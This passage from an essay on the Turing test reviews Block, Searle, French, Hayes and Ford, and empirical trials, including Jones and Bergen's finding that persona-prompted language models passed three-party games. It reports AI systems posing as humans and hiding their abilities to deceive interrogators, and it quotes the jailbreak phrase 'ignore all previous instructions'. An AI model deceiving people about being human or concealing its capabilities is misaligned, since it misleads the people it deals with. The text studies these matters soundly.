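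*There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) refined the estimate. A stored reply is useless if it is too far away to reach the interrogator in time, and allowing for this cuts the limit from about 37 seconds to about 27. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density, a terabit per cubic centimetre, would last less than six seconds. By the same arithmetic, Turing's five minutes of questioning would require a table with about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries. Even if the physics is badly wrong and the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the machine would still fail within five minutes.

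Shieber accepted that Block's machine is conceivable, and noted that Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched a similar one in 1956. But he claimed that any physically possible machine that keeps passing must have a compact general capacity, one that doesn't rely on memorising the answers. That seems correct, provided the questions are unpredictable and the replies are the machine's own. Shieber gave a six-line program that, like Block's chess player, passes two tests at once by relaying each interrogator's remarks to the other. He also pointed out that a transcript gives a reader much weaker evidence than the interrogator had, because the reader can't tell whether someone arranged the questions beforehand.

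Showing that a machine has a compact general capacity does not yet show that it is intelligent. At a conference in 1978, Dennett had already proposed amending Block's criterion to require that a machine avoid an exponential explosion of search. Block replied that this gives up behaviourism, because it sets a condition on the machine's internal workings. He also called it ad hoc, and imagined a computer that mimics a philosopher by calculating the path of every particle in her body. Such a computer needs no giant table, but Block suggested that it would be calculating paths rather than doing philosophy.

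Block was right that the amendment requires looking inside the machine. The charge that it is ad hoc is weaker, since memorisation is why people call the lookup machine unintelligent. The particle example is weaker still, because anyone who thinks the right processing is enough for intelligence may say that an exact simulation of a philosopher includes that processing. Block made a similar suggestion about a computer that simulates a person's psychology, but later told Shieber that the suggestion went too far.

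### Whether the machine's behaviour is good enough

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agreed with Block that the machine isn't intelligent, but argued in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that this is because of faults in its linguistic behaviour. He concluded that the example supports a kind of behaviourism, and cited Wittgenstein's view that, as far as psychology is concerned, "there may be chaos inside".

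This reply works only if something is wrong with the machine's behaviour, and it is hard to say what. If an interrogator could find a bad answer within the hour, the programmers would have made a mistake that they could in principle correct. The machine can't discuss this morning's news, but Block pointed out that an intelligent castaway couldn't either.

The time limit is a better candidate. After an hour the machine has no stored replies left, whereas a person could carry on. Block answered that people run out too, since nobody could pass a test lasting 500 years. He later granted that people with unlimited memory and motivation could perhaps go on for ever, but he thought a behaviourist couldn't say so, because it means separating memory and motivation from thought. A defender of Ben-Yami could insist that what a machine would do in the second hour is still behaviour. That is true, but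 it would be odd if the machine were unintelligent in the first hour because it was silent in the second, since a person who died at the end of the first hour would also fall silent.

### The Chinese room

Searle presented his argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Its target was what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. He argued in roughly these steps:

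1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a supply of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to symbols that come in, and they identify the symbols only by their shapes.
2. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The rules are so good that his answers are as convincing as a native speaker's.
3. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. If the questions come in English, he understands them and answers in the ordinary way.
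4. He has done everything that a computer running the program would do. Running the program is therefore not enough for understanding, and a computer wouldn't understand Chinese by running it either.

Searle accepted that some machines can think, because he regarded the brain as a machine that thinks through its biological powers. He denied only that a machine could understand just by running a program.

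According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and his working notes, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle responded by having the man memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The man is now the whole system and could work outdoors, but he still has no idea what the symbols mean.

Supporters of the systems reply can answer that one head may contain two sets of abilities. A man might memorise rules for manipulating numbers without knowing that they encode chess positions, and someone who decodes his answers might find that they are excellent moves. The man doesn't know that he is playing chess, but it is natural to say that good chess is being played. Searle objected that the only reason to believe in a second, Chinese-speaking system in the same head is that the man can pass the Turing test,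 and whether passing shows understanding was the original question. That is a fair complaint, but Searle also assumes what he needs to show if he relies on the man's report that he doesn't understand Chinese. The report settles whether the man understands, and we need a further argument to conclude that nothing else does.

According to the robot reply, the symbols in the room have no meaning because nothing connects them to the world. If the computer were in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, its word for "hamburger" would be connected to hamburgers. Searle answered that anyone who makes this reply already concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot. The camera's signals reach him as more Chinese symbols, and some of the symbols he hands out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know any of this. He is again asking whether the man understands,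 so the robot reply needs the systems reply to support it.

There are reasons to distrust the intuition behind the Chinese room. Block, who had used similar examples with little people operating a robot from inside, reported an objection by William Lycan. Someone who shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside a working brain would see only molecules bouncing about, and might find it just as absurd that this was anybody's experience. The picture of a man shuffling slips of paper also understates the work involved. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) reports that the largest version of the language model Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Producing one word or piece of a word takes about two arithmetical steps per parameter, so a man doing one step a second would need more than 4,000 years. That doesn't refute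 Searle, but our intuition about what such a man would understand is probably weak evidence.

### Intelligence and understanding

Block objected to one kind of process, an extremely simple search through an enormous memory. He accepted that other programs might be intelligent, and he rejected Searle's conclusion about programs in general. Searle's argument applies to every program, however sophisticated, because the man in the room could follow any of them by hand. It would therefore apply to a machine that learns and reasons its way to its replies, but Block's argument would not.

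Shieber's calculation doesn't refute Searle's Chinese room argument, since the rule book needn't be a table and could be compact. Shieber dismissed the argument as resting on an article of faith "too woolly to argue against", without answering it.

Someone who uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to do things well can accept Searle's conclusion and still call the room intelligent. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) draws a related distinction between performing tasks well and being conscious. The Chinese room is therefore an objection to the performance criterion only if intelligence has to include understanding in Searle's sense, while Block's machine is an objection even without that assumption.

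### Lookup tables and performance tests

The performance criterion also judges a machine by its outputs, which a lookup table can supply. Turing's sample sum used two five-digit numbers. There are 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers, and a table of all their sums would take about 18 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick. A device that only looked up answers in this table would get full marks on any test of five-digit addition.

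Adding more kinds of task doesn't remove the difficulty in principle. Block argued that an intelligent creature's senses could be digital, like a camera with a fixed number of dots, so that it could receive only finitely many sequences of stimuli in a given time. Programmers could in principle list those too, and build a robot that acts as intelligently as a person in every situation but looks up every movement. This robot would meet any criterion for intelligence based only on behaviour over a limited period.

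In practice, the table grows very fast as the test gets harder. A table for adding two twenty-digit numbers would need more than 10³⁹ entries, so a system that adds such numbers reliably is almost certainly not looking up the answers. But this inference holds only if the examiner can choose freely among all the problems. A table of 1,000 answers is enough to pass a fixed benchmark of 1,000 questions, so such a benchmark is much easier to pass by memory than an unrestricted conversation.

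This is already a practical problem, because language models learn from huge collections of text that may include the benchmarks. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers hide one answer option in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in. Leading commercial models have reconstructed missing options from MMLU, a widely used benchmark, far more often than chance would allow. This indicates that the models had seen the questions before, but not that they could answer them only by recalling them.

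A scoring rule can also penalise storage. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* divides the logarithm of the number of entries in a table by the number of bits needed to store the table, so the score falls towards zero as the table grows. Measures that treat intelligence as compression use a similar idea. These measures can exclude Block's machine, but only because they depend on what is inside it, as Block said a criterion must.

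### Whether language models resemble Block's machine

Millière and Buckner ask whether language models are "Blockheads come to life". The suspicion is reasonable because the models train on a large part of the internet, including many conversations, and experiments have shown that neural networks can memorise millions of examples with randomly assigned labels, where there is no rule to learn. They propose treating mere memory lookup as the null hypothesis, to be accepted unless the evidence rules it out. They conclude that models can repeat long passages from their training text but can also flexibly combine patterns from it to produce something new.

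Shieber's arithmetic rules out the hypothesis that a language model is literally a lookup table. If each of Llama 2's 70 billion parameters takes 16 bits, the model holds about 10¹² bits. An exhaustive table of that size could cover only about 40 letters, or eight words, of unrestricted questioning. The model couldn't store even its training text word for word, since it learned from two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and has only about half a bit of storage for each. This fits the finding in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) that models memorise some passages verbatim, but extremely rarely relative to their behaviour as a whole.

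That leaves something closer to Block's hybrid, a partial table that finds near matches and fills the gaps with statistical tricks. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) argues that this cannot be the whole explanation. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12, so a system that handles new cases reliably needs more than stored answers. Yetman proposes that models use internal representations, much as a traveller uses a map. An internal state represents a feature if it carries information about that feature, the system can use that information, and using it helps to cause behaviour that holds up when circumstances change. Researchers can look for such states by altering them and checking whether the model's output changes to match.

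Yetman concludes that representations drive some of what language models do, though much of the rest could still be memorisation. If that is right, the models have at least some of the richer processing that Block's machine lacks. Yetman takes no position on whether this processing amounts to understanding, and Searle would say it doesn't.

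## Whether human-likeness is too narrow a standard

Some critics have worried that an intelligent machine could fail the Turing test because it isn't human. This is the opposite of the cases Block and Searle imagined, in which something could pass without thinking or understanding. Turing granted that an intelligent machine could fail, so the possibility alone doesn't refute him. The critics have to show that this would happen so often that the test is useless, or that trying to pass the test does harm.

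### The Seagull Test

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) accepted that any machine able to pass the test would be intelligent, but doubted that any would pass in the foreseeable future. He illustrated the problem with an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Two philosophers there try to define flight. Moving through the air isn't enough, because a thrown pebble does that. Clouds and balloons stay up without flying, and penguins have wings and feathers but can't fly. So the philosophers adopt a test instead. They track a seagull and a candidate machine on two radar screens, run any experiment they like, and certify that the machine can fly if they can never tell which is which.

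This test correctly excludes pebbles and soap bubbles, but it also excludes helicopters, jets, bats and albatrosses, and it might exclude a seagull from another island. The philosophers reply that failing the test doesn't prove that something can't fly, since they wanted only a sufficient condition for flight.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends Turing with much the same reply, calling the charge of chauvinism "completely beside the point" because he never said a machine must pass the test to be intelligent. But French's islanders already give this answer, and he objects that a test almost nothing can pass is of little use. Suppose an observer gives a machine a 10% chance of being intelligent, 1% of intelligent machines pass, and no unintelligent ones do. A pass would prove the machine intelligent, but nearly every trial would end in failure, which would lower the probability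 only to about 9.9%.

### Rating Flugblogs

French therefore needed a reason to think that intelligent machines would nearly always fail. His reason was that the interrogator could ask what he called subcognitive questions, whose answers depend on unconscious associations between ideas. She first asks these questions of a sample of people from the witnesses' culture. During the test she asks both witnesses the same questions, and picks as the human the one whose answers are closer to the sample's average.

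One version uses word priming. People recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread" than if they have just seen "dog". The interrogator measures people's recognition times for a list of words, then compares the witnesses' times with them. To match people's times, a machine would need to encode how strongly each idea calls up every other idea in a typical human mind.

French's other questions look more ordinary than tests of reaction time, which a critic might say have nothing to do with intelligence. On a scale from 0 to 10, how plausible is "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, or of air-filled bags that people wear on their feet to walk on water? How good is "Flugly" as a name for a teddy bear, or for a glamorous film star? French thought Flugblogs a terrible name for a cereal because it calls up words like "ugh", "thug", "blob" and "bog". Flugly suits a teddy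 bear because it calls up "snugly", "cuddly" and the Ugly Duckling. A machine can't look these words up, and the interrogator can invent as many as she likes.

The interrogator might also use everyday words, asking for ratings of dry leaves as hiding places or grand pianos as wheelbarrows. No definition of dry leaves mentions that children hide in piles of them, but most people think of it at once. French argued that nobody could ban such questions without also banning questions about categories and analogies, which any test of intelligence should include. He thought the questions could even reveal what a witness's body is like. A person with eyes on their knees would have different associations with crawling, bicycles and long trousers, and enough questions would expose the difference, though the position of our eyes has nothing to do with intelligence.

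The argument rests on the premise that only a being that has experienced the world as humans do would answer as humans do. French made a good case that people's answers come from a lifetime of experience. But a machine might be able to give the same answers without that experience, because people have written much of it down.

### Associations learned from text

In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, Turney (2001) tried to get the answers from the web. His program used a search engine to count how often words appeared near each other on about 350 million indexed pages. To rate Flugly as a name, it looked for words beginning with "Flu" near "actress", "accountant" and "bear", then converted the frequencies to a scale from 1 to 10. Flugly scored 1 for a Hollywood actress, 2 for an accountant in a W. C. Fields film and 10 for a teddy bear, the same order that French had given. But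 some of the counts were tiny. The only match for an actress came from the word "Fluid" on a page about a milk advertising campaign.

French and Labiouse (2001), in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, tried Turney's program on other examples. It gave "slimeballs" about the same low rating as "kangaroos" as a description of lawyers, whereas 26 undergraduates thought "slimeballs" was one of the best matches. It also chose John, out of 20 men's and women's names, as the best name for a mother. These results show that the program was too crude, but not that text lacks the information needed to answer such questions.

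French and Labiouse added that a better program wouldn't let the machine pass, because an interrogator could try her questions on the program beforehand and keep only those it got wrong. This would work if she could study the machine in advance. But an interrogator who may search without limit for any remaining difference could probably also tell many intelligent people apart from the sample, so her success would be weak evidence about the machine's intelligence.

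French later softened his premise. In *Dusting Off the Turing Test* (2012), he allowed that a machine might answer even the Flugblogs question if it could analyse recordings of what millions of people had seen, heard and read. He also described a question about what happens when a person puts their palms together, folds down their middle fingers until the knuckles touch, and tries to part each of the other pairs of fingers. The ring fingers won't separate. A machine without fingers can't try this, but French pointed out that someone had probably already described the result online.

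Language models learn from this kind of record, and *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) tested their associations directly against the judgments of 60 Italian speakers. The speakers saw a real word and two invented ones, and chose the invented word closer in meaning to the real one. A simple program called fastText, which learns from text what meanings go with short strings of letters, matched the speakers' choices 66.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Five language models scored between 48.5% and 58.8%, and only one of their results was reliably above chance. Telling the models to answer as a native speaker didn't help.

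The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. The experimenters had used fastText to select the words, which gave it an advantage, but it has no body either, so its success still counts against French's premise. Chen and colleagues suggest that language models may do worse because they process text in chunks that often split the letter patterns people respond to.

The same experiment exposes a problem with French's scoring rule. Two participants picked at random would give the same answer about the invented words in slightly under 60% of trials, so FastText agreed with the participants more often than they agreed with each other. A machine that has learned from millions of writers might come closer to the average answer than the human witness does, and French's interrogator would then pick the machine as the human.

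Free association may be a better way to tell a machine from a person. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 language models by having them list what came to mind for abstract words. The researchers sorted the answers into categories such as bodily experience, emotion and verbal association, then compared each model's mix of categories for each word with the human mix. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate above 0.9. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions than people did, and larger models were not reliably closer to people. When models instead rated words on similar dimensions, the best one reached a correlation of about 0.76, against a human ceiling of 0.89. These ratings resemble French's own questions, which may therefore now be among the easier ones for a machine.

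French's premise is too strong, because machines can pick up many human associations from text. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) found that models that learned from language alone had poor knowledge of sensation and movement, and a prepared interrogator could probably still exploit such gaps. But French's main conclusion doesn't depend on the premise. Associations with teddy bears and cereal names are evidence of a human upbringing, and a machine could lack them and still reason very well. Turney rejected the premise but agreed for this reason that the test is too demanding.

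### A poor experiment

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the computer scientists Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford criticized the test as a goal for research. They conceded that Turing hadn't meant it to define intelligence, but they worried about its influence on AI, and cited a 1993 textbook that defined the field as the attempt to build a system that could reliably pass the test.

They argued first that the imitation game is a badly designed experiment, because the machine succeeds when the judge finds no difference between the witnesses. That result could mean that the machine is intelligent or that the judge asked the wrong questions. Their example was colour words. Research suggested that American women use a wider range of them than men do, so a good judge in the man-woman game would notice who says "crimson" and who says "red". Nobody knows how many signs like this there are,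 so there is no way to tell when a judge has looked hard enough.

Experimenters can limit this weakness by including a crude program that interrogators ought to catch. If the interrogators miss it, a pass by a better machine means little. Experimenters can also decide beforehand how small a difference between the machine and humans would count as a pass.

Hayes and Ford also complained that the test can't measure partial progress. It can do so for machines that can hold a conversation, where a rise in win rate from 10% to 30% is partial progress, but not for other kinds of ability. A machine with the abilities of a dog would score nothing, although Hayes and Ford thought building one would be an interesting challenge for AI.

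Their argument that the test is circular is weaker. They said the test measures "human conversational competence", and that the only available account of this competence is the ability to pass the test. This would be a serious fault in a definition, but if a pass is only evidence of intelligence, we can compare it with other evidence, such as whether the machine can solve unfamiliar problems. They also said that half of all people would fail, since the interrogator must call one of the two players a machine. But nearly every human would win against a poor machine, and people would lose half their games only if interrogators could do no better than guess.

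### Rewarding concealment

Hayes and Ford's best argument is that the imitation game calls for "an artificial con artist" rather than an artificial intelligence. To win, a machine must hide any inhuman talent, manage the impression it makes, and persuade the interrogator that its human rival is the machine. One winner of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots, sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced and corrected it at human speed. Some judges in the contest took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-constructed paragraphs.

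Gonçalves replies that Turing excluded machines built specifically to pass the test, though this claim is disputed. Otherwise, he says, an interrogator would be like a physicist who has to check for sabotage before every experiment. But even if Turing intended the exclusion, it wouldn't solve the problem, because a machine that had learned everything through honest teaching might still add much faster than a person and would have to conceal this to win.

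Gonçalves also replies to the charge that the test is biased towards humans. He attributes the focus on human language to Turing's critics, Jefferson and Polanyi, and cites the philosopher Karl Popper's rule that the idealisations in an imaginary experiment should be concessions to one's opponent. He considers Hayes and Ford's reading anachronistic because they judged a thought experiment as if it were a design for a practical one. This is a good defence of Turing's choice in 1950, but it doesn't show that AI researchers in 1995 should have aimed at the same thing, which is what Hayes and Ford were disputing.

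### Flight without feathers

Hayes and Ford compared AI to the history of flight. For centuries, people who wanted to fly tried to copy birds, and a 1911 textbook on aeroplane design still included flapping wings. Hayes and Ford thought imitation was sensible at first, when nobody knew which features of a bird mattered. But progress came when engineers stopped imitating birds and set functional goals. The Wright brothers dealt separately with power, lift, stability and steering, using devices that no bird has. Through experiments with artificial flyers, researchers also discovered the principle of the airfoil, which they could then recognise in a gull's wing. On this analogy, disguising a capable machine as a human would be like gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane.

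The comparison with flight is a strong argument against using human-likeness to measure success, since people don't judge a jet by whether it can land on a branch as a bird can. It is a weaker argument about how to make progress. Language models acquired their broad abilities largely by learning to predict text that people had written, which is a form of imitation. Gonçalves counts it as a scientific discovery that machines can master language from patterns of use, without hand-written rules. Copying humans has been more productive in AI than copying birds was in aviation, even if resembling a human is still the wrong final test.

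### The Turing trap

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson objects to the social effects of imitation. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he distinguishes automation, in which machines replace human labour, from augmentation, in which they help people do new things. Workers whose skills remain indispensable can insist on a share of the wealth they help create. If machines can replace them, they lose that bargaining power, and with it the political power to demand a share by other means. He thinks aiming at human-like AI leads towards this trap.

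Brynjolfsson also argues that automating existing work produces less value than making new things possible. If the mythical inventor Daedalus had built machines 3,500 years ago to do every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, clay pots and horse-drawn carts, but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services. He says about 60% of people now work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940.

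Brynjolfsson nevertheless thinks three groups favour automation too much. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know the task is possible. Managers find it easier to replace a worker than to reorganise a business. Governments tax labour more heavily than capital. In 2021, the top US federal rate was 37% on wages but 20% on long-term capital gains. He would replace the Turing test with benchmarks for things that people can't do alone. In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012), French likewise argued that computers should interact with humans rather than imitate them.

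Gonçalves replies that the line between automation and augmentation is vague. A nineteenth-century knitting frame augmented its operator but put several other textile workers out of work. Brynjolfsson's main example of augmentation is Amazon, which reinvented the bookshop instead of giving existing shops robot cashiers. Gonçalves asks whether the machines in an Amazon warehouse augment the workers or the workers augment the machines. Brynjolfsson accepts part of this criticism, writing that most technologies have elements of both and that the distinction can be "trickier in practice". The distinction can still hold in clear cases, and Brynjolfsson's worry about bargaining power doesn't require every technology to be purely one or the other.

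The link to the Turing test is the weakest part of his argument. Managers would want to cut labour costs, and tax codes would favour capital, even if Turing had never written his paper. A machine also doesn't have to resemble a worker to replace one. Accounting software can take over a bookkeeper's tasks without being able to chat. A chatbot that passed for a bookkeeper in conversation could still be useless at the accounts. Employers care about performance, so a test that scored machines on how much human work they can do would encourage replacement more directly than the imitation game does.

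## What happened when the test was run

Researchers have run versions of the imitation game since the early 1970s. Early programs did well only when they played a character whose odd replies seemed natural. Some language models can now win three-party games against ordinary people, but their success depends heavily on the character they are instructed to play.

### Early programs

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described the program ELIZA in 1966. Its best-known script imitates a psychotherapist who mostly turns patients' statements into questions. The program looks for a keyword in each sentence, matches the sentence to a template for that keyword, swaps words such as "my" and "your", and puts what is left into a stock reply. One template covers anything that begins with "I am". If a user types "I am worried about my exams", ELIZA can answer "How long have you been worried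 about your exams?" The same rule turns "I am the Eiffel Tower" into "How long have you been the Eiffel Tower?" When the program finds no keyword, it replies with something like "Please go on".

Weizenbaum was alarmed at how readily people confided in ELIZA. His secretary, who had watched him write the program, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Researchers now use the term ELIZA effect for people's tendency to credit a simple program with understanding. ELIZA's role as a therapist contributed a good deal to this impression. Weizenbaum pointed out that a patient who mentions a boat trip and hears "Tell me about boats" will assume the therapist has a reason for asking, not that he knows nothing about boats.

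In 1972 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby tested a program called PARRY, which played a patient with paranoid schizophrenia. Psychiatrists interviewed PARRY and real patients by teletype, and Colby's team sent the transcripts to other psychiatrists, who did no better than chance at identifying the program. This was a much easier test than Turing's. The interviewers were rating how paranoid each patient seemed rather than trying to detect a machine, and the psychiatrists who read the transcripts couldn't ask questions. PARRY's character also made it seem natural for the program to change the subject or take offence at a harmless question.

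The Loebner Prize, an annual contest funded by the businessman Hugh Loebner, ran from 1991 to 2019. Judges exchanged typed messages with chatbots and people and tried to tell them apart. The first winner's chosen topic was "whimsical conversation", so a remark that didn't follow from the last one could pass for wit. According to *A Rigorous Turing Test*, the best chatbot each year received a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars. A program that fooled half the judges in a three-party test would have won a silver medal and $25,000, and one that passed a harder test requiring a robot body would have won a gold medal and $100,000. No program won silver or gold, though the organisers varied the length of the games from 5 to 25 minutes. Biever (2023) reported in *The Easy Intelligence Tests That AI Chatbots Fail* that the contest stopped because Loebner had died and the money had run out.

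In 2014 the University of Reading held a contest on the 60th anniversary of Turing's death. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and convinced 33% of the judges that it was human. Turing had predicted that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time, and the organisers mistook this for a pass mark, so they announced that the chatbot had passed the Turing test. Its score was well below what a Loebner silver medal required. Judges could attribute the chatbot's clumsy English to the boy's nationality and its ignorance to his age.

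### Language models in short games

"Human or Not?", an online game launched in 2023, was one of the first large trials of language models. About 1.5 million people played it, and *A Rigorous Turing Test* reports a total of more than 10 million conversations. Each player chatted for two minutes with a hidden partner, either another player or a chatbot. Players identified the chatbots about 60% of the time. Some players pretended to be chatbots to mislead their partners, whereas the human witness in Turing's game tries to help the interrogator.

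Jones and his colleagues then ran two-party tests with a five-minute limit. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of its games and a later model, GPT-4o, in 77%. The models' instructions described someone young and "kind of sassy" who didn't know much and was "pretty bad at math".

These percentages are hard to interpret, because an interrogator who sees one witness at a time can call nearly all of them human. In a three-party test, the interrogator knows that exactly one witness is a machine and can compare the two witnesses' answers. Older language models did badly in this format. In one experiment with ChatGPT-4, interrogators identified the machine in nine out of ten seven-minute games. The probability of getting exactly nine out of ten right by guessing is 0.98%, which is a reason to think that the interrogators weren't guessing. The experimenter mistakenly took this figure to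 be the model's probability of passing the test.

### Jones and Bergen's three-party test

Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the largest three-party experiment so far, analysing 1,023 five-minute games in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego, then repeated the experiment with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness, and wasn't told during the rounds whether any verdict was right.

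The interrogator had a split screen with one witness on each side. In each conversation, the interrogator sent the first message and the two then took turns, with a limit of 300 characters per message. The machine's replies came after a delay based on message length, so that its speed wouldn't give it away. At the end, the interrogator said which witness was human and gave a confidence rating and a reason. The median conversation had eight messages, so the interrogator typically judged each witness on about four replies.

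The machines were ELIZA and three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B. The basic prompt told the model it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also supplied recent news and facts that the participants would know, such as their pay or the psychology courses on offer that term. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMA also received a persona prompt, which told them to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and tended to use slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona after trying five prompts on seven models.

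Here are the machines' win rates:

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Combined | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5, persona prompt | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMA-3.1, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | Not tested |
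| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | Not tested |

GPT-4.5 beat its human opponent in almost three-quarters of its games with the persona prompt, and about half as often with the basic prompt. With the basic prompt, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, in either group of participants.

The last column comes from a later experiment, in which 205 people from Prolific played 396 games. Every game lasted the full 15 minutes, and the median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 instead.

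### From "not below chance" to "indistinguishable"

If interrogators can't tell a machine from a human, the machine should win about half its games. Jones and Bergen found that the win rates of the models with persona prompts weren't significantly below 50%, so they concluded that interrogators couldn't reliably pick out the human.

Hayes and Ford had objected to the imitation game in general because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, and their objection applies to this reasoning too. Bored interrogators who clicked at random would give every machine a win rate of 50%. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to rule this out. The interrogators caught ELIZA in 77% of the five-minute games, so most of them were paying attention and the experiment could detect a large difference between a machine and a person.

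But identifying ELIZA doesn't show that the experiment could detect a small difference. The undergraduates judged LLaMA to be the human in 49 of 108 games, or 45%. Guessing would produce a result that low about one time in five. But if we treat the games as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 55%, so the students may have been identifying LLaMA as much as 64% of the time. Even if they could identify it 60% of the time, an experiment of this size would miss that about one time in three, so "not significantly below 50%" is a rather weak result here.

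On Prolific, LLaMA won 90 of 139 games, or 65%, which is significantly above 50%. The gap between this and the other group's 45% is too large to be chance, so the combined figure of 56% doesn't describe either group well. It is also odd to call a witness that wins 65% of the time indistinguishable from a human, because the Prolific interrogators were responding to some difference between LLaMA and the people it played against, which they took as a sign of being human.

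Jones and Bergen suggest that the undergraduates did better because they had more in common with the human witnesses and could ask about the latest slang or where to get lunch on campus. If so, whether LLaMA passes depends on who the interrogators are, and a single win rate means little without a description of them.

The case for GPT-4.5 is much stronger because it rests on a measured difference rather than a failure to find one. GPT-4.5 won significantly more than half its games in both groups, and even the students picked it as the human over their fellow students 69% of the time.

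The 15-minute games partly address the worry that five minutes is too short. GPT-5 won 59% of them, only just significantly above chance, and LLaMA won 56%. But LLaMA had won 65% of the shorter games on Prolific, and ELIZA's win rate fell from 27% to 17%. Either drop could be due to chance, but together they suggest the extra time helped the interrogators a little. Jones and Bergen didn't repeat the longer games with undergraduates, who had been the better interrogators.

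### What the persona prompt adds

The prompt affected the results more than anything else in the experiment. The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73%, even though the model had the same knowledge and reasoning ability in every game, so its success can't simply reflect its intelligence.

Jones and Bergen deny that this undermines the pass. Every program needs instructions, they argue, and ELIZA's behaviour also comes from rules that a person wrote. Developers could train a model to behave the same way without a written prompt. Turing would probably have agreed, since in 1952 he allowed the machine all sorts of tricks. But the basic prompt had already told the models what the game was and what they had to do, and they still couldn't work out how to act, so people worked it out for them. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models may lack "the ability to figure out what it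 would take to appear human-like".

GPT-4.5 was told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, but the human witnesses were given no such instruction. Jones and Bergen wonder whether people would have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had been. That experiment would be easy to run, and it would show how much of the model's lead comes from the character.

Jones and Bergen also argue that superficial tricks can't be the whole explanation, because a machine in a three-party test has to seem more human than a real person, not just plausible. That doesn't follow, because an interrogator who judges by slang and typing errors will choose the witness with the more convincing slang, however good the other is at everything else. A better argument is that a model has to keep giving sensible replies for the whole game, which ELIZA fails to do. Experimenters could test how much ability a model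 needs by giving the same persona to a much weaker language model, which the main experiments didn't do.

### Which cues interrogators used

Turing expected interrogators to ask about sums, chess and poetry. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of Jones and Bergen's games, asking about the witness's day or job, and in 50% they asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences. They asked directly whether the witness was human in 19%, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

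The interrogators' reasons for their verdicts fit this pattern. The most common kind, at 27%, concerned style, such as a typing error or a more human choice of words. Another 23% concerned how the conversation went, such as whether a witness kept avoiding questions. Many interrogators had only a gut feeling.

Interrogators often asked about the weather or about human experiences, but these were among the least effective strategies, probably because language models are trained on many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Interrogators did best when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message intended to make a model abandon its instructions (such as "ignore all previous instructions"). But few people tried either, and those who did may simply have been better interrogators.

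Interrogators were unusually accurate when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something that any AI should know. Under the performance criterion, a gap in knowledge counts against a machine, but in this test the lack of such gaps helped interrogators identify machines.

No personal characteristic consistently predicted success, including age, knowledge of language models and frequent use of chatbots. Undergraduates asked more logic and maths questions than people from Prolific, but they were more accurate with almost every strategy, so the questions alone don't explain their advantage.

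ELIZA's wins are partly evidence of the ELIZA effect, since it is hard to see how an attentive interrogator could choose it over a person. But many of the people who chose ELIZA said that it didn't behave like an AI. One thought it was sarcastic, and another thought it was too rude to be an AI. These interrogators chose ELIZA because it didn't fit their picture of AI as polite and helpful, not because they credited it with understanding.

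### The Canterbury experiment

*A Rigorous Turing Test*, by Sharon Temtsin and colleagues at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand (revised August 2026), reached the opposite result. They followed Copeland's reading of Turing, in which the pass mark comes from a game where a man pretends to be a woman. They set no time limit, because Turing mentioned five minutes only in his forecast.

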